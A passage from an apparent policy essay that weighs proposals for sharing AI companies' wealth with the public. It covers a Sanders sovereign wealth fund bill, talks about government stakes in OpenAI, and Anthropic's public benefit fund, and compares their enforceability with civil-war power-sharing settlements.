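The most ambitious proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to transfer half of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 per American if all of it went on direct payments.

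According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Treasury would collect the shares and penalize companies that underpaid. A company that moved its legal address abroad would still be covered if it were managed from the United States. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions they considered harmful.

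The fund's income would be less secure. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5 per cent of its shares every year to meet its obligation. After ten years it would own about 30 per cent of the companies instead of half, and have less voting power. A fall in the companies' value would also reduce the public's dividend, so the summary's claim that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

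A later Congress could also cut the dividend. In Alaska, which the bill's supporters cite as a model, the governor cut the annual payment from the state's oil fund by about half in 2016, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. This happened even though Alaskans had votes and independent courts, and the fund itself was intact. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

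The Trump administration has discussed a voluntary version. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) describes preliminary talks about companies giving the government shares, possibly to finance a dividend for households. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the stake under discussion at 5 per cent. In April, OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen.

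For every $1 trillion a company is worth, a 5 per cent stake is worth $50 billion. That would be a one-time payment of about $150 to each American, or about $6 to each person in the world.

Shares are harder to take back than a promise of future donations, because the government would already own them. Households would still depend on politicians to pass on the money. The government would also have a conflict of interest as both regulator and shareholder. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on a 5 per cent stake. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such stakes overlook their civic benefits.

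Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. If so, they are offering a share while the government can still hurt or help them, as the threat account would predict. They might lose interest in sharing once they no longer needed the insurance.

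While preparing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company, if its stockholders approved. It said that about 20 per cent of its shares would go to the "public good" overall. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund or choose who benefits.

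| Arrangement | Who could enforce it | What a breach would cost | Whose goodwill payment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit's 26% | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | A lawsuit, and perhaps a court order | The nonprofit's directors, who decide how to spend the money |
| Sanders bill | The Treasury against companies, voters against Congress | Penalties for companies, lost votes for politicians | Later Congresses |
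| Voluntary stake for the US government | The government, once it owned the shares | Undecided | Companies at first, then politicians |
| Anthropic's fund | Nobody outside the company so far | Mainly its reputation | Stockholders, then Anthropic |

A fund held for the public also gives politicians something to fight over, as EFFORT did in Tigray. Giving each citizen shares directly would avoid this, but people who need money may sell them early. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s.

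People outside the United States have the weakest position. The Sanders bill and the proposed government stake would pay Americans. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to benefit everyone, but a farmer in Malawi can't vote for Delaware's attorney general, and her government can't withhold much that OpenAI needs.

### Where the comparison with civil war fails

The Capital and the Delta divided a fixed income, whereas AI may make the total grow, which could make peaceful sharing much easier. In the earlier model, the Delta fought rather than let its chance of winning fall from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, because waiting was worth far less than the $4.8 billion it could expect from fighting. If peace would raise the oil income elevenfold from next year, and war would prevent that growth, the Delta would keep the peace. Waiting would then be worth $4.96 billion, because even a 4 per cent share of the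 larger income is valuable.

This works only if the Delta can be sure of its 4 per cent. If its chance of winning fell to zero, the Capital would have no reason to pay it anything next year, however much the income had grown. Growth makes sharing more affordable for the owners, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to share.

The United States also has courts that companies usually obey, which the parties to a civil war rarely have, so a missed payment can lead to a lawsuit rather than fighting. But judges enforce an agreement's current terms, and OpenAI changed its terms legally. Judges also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI could make those officials unnecessary to a ruler.

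Unlike the parties to a civil war settlement, AI companies and the public don't have to disarm in front of people who recently tried to kill them, so a suspicious delay is much less likely to cause panic. They can try a small dividend and enlarge it later. But without an immediate danger, they may also find it easier to put off an agreement until one side no longer needs it.

The hardest difference to allow for is how large the shift in power could be. If Drago and Laine are right, ordinary people could lose their value as workers, taxpayers and soldiers at about the same time. White South Africans gave up control of the army but kept capital they could move abroad, and Renamo's supporters could still vote. The Tajik opposition is perhaps the closest earlier case, because it had few protections left and lost its last senior minister nine years after the peace deal, but young men from its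 home valleys could still find work in Russia.
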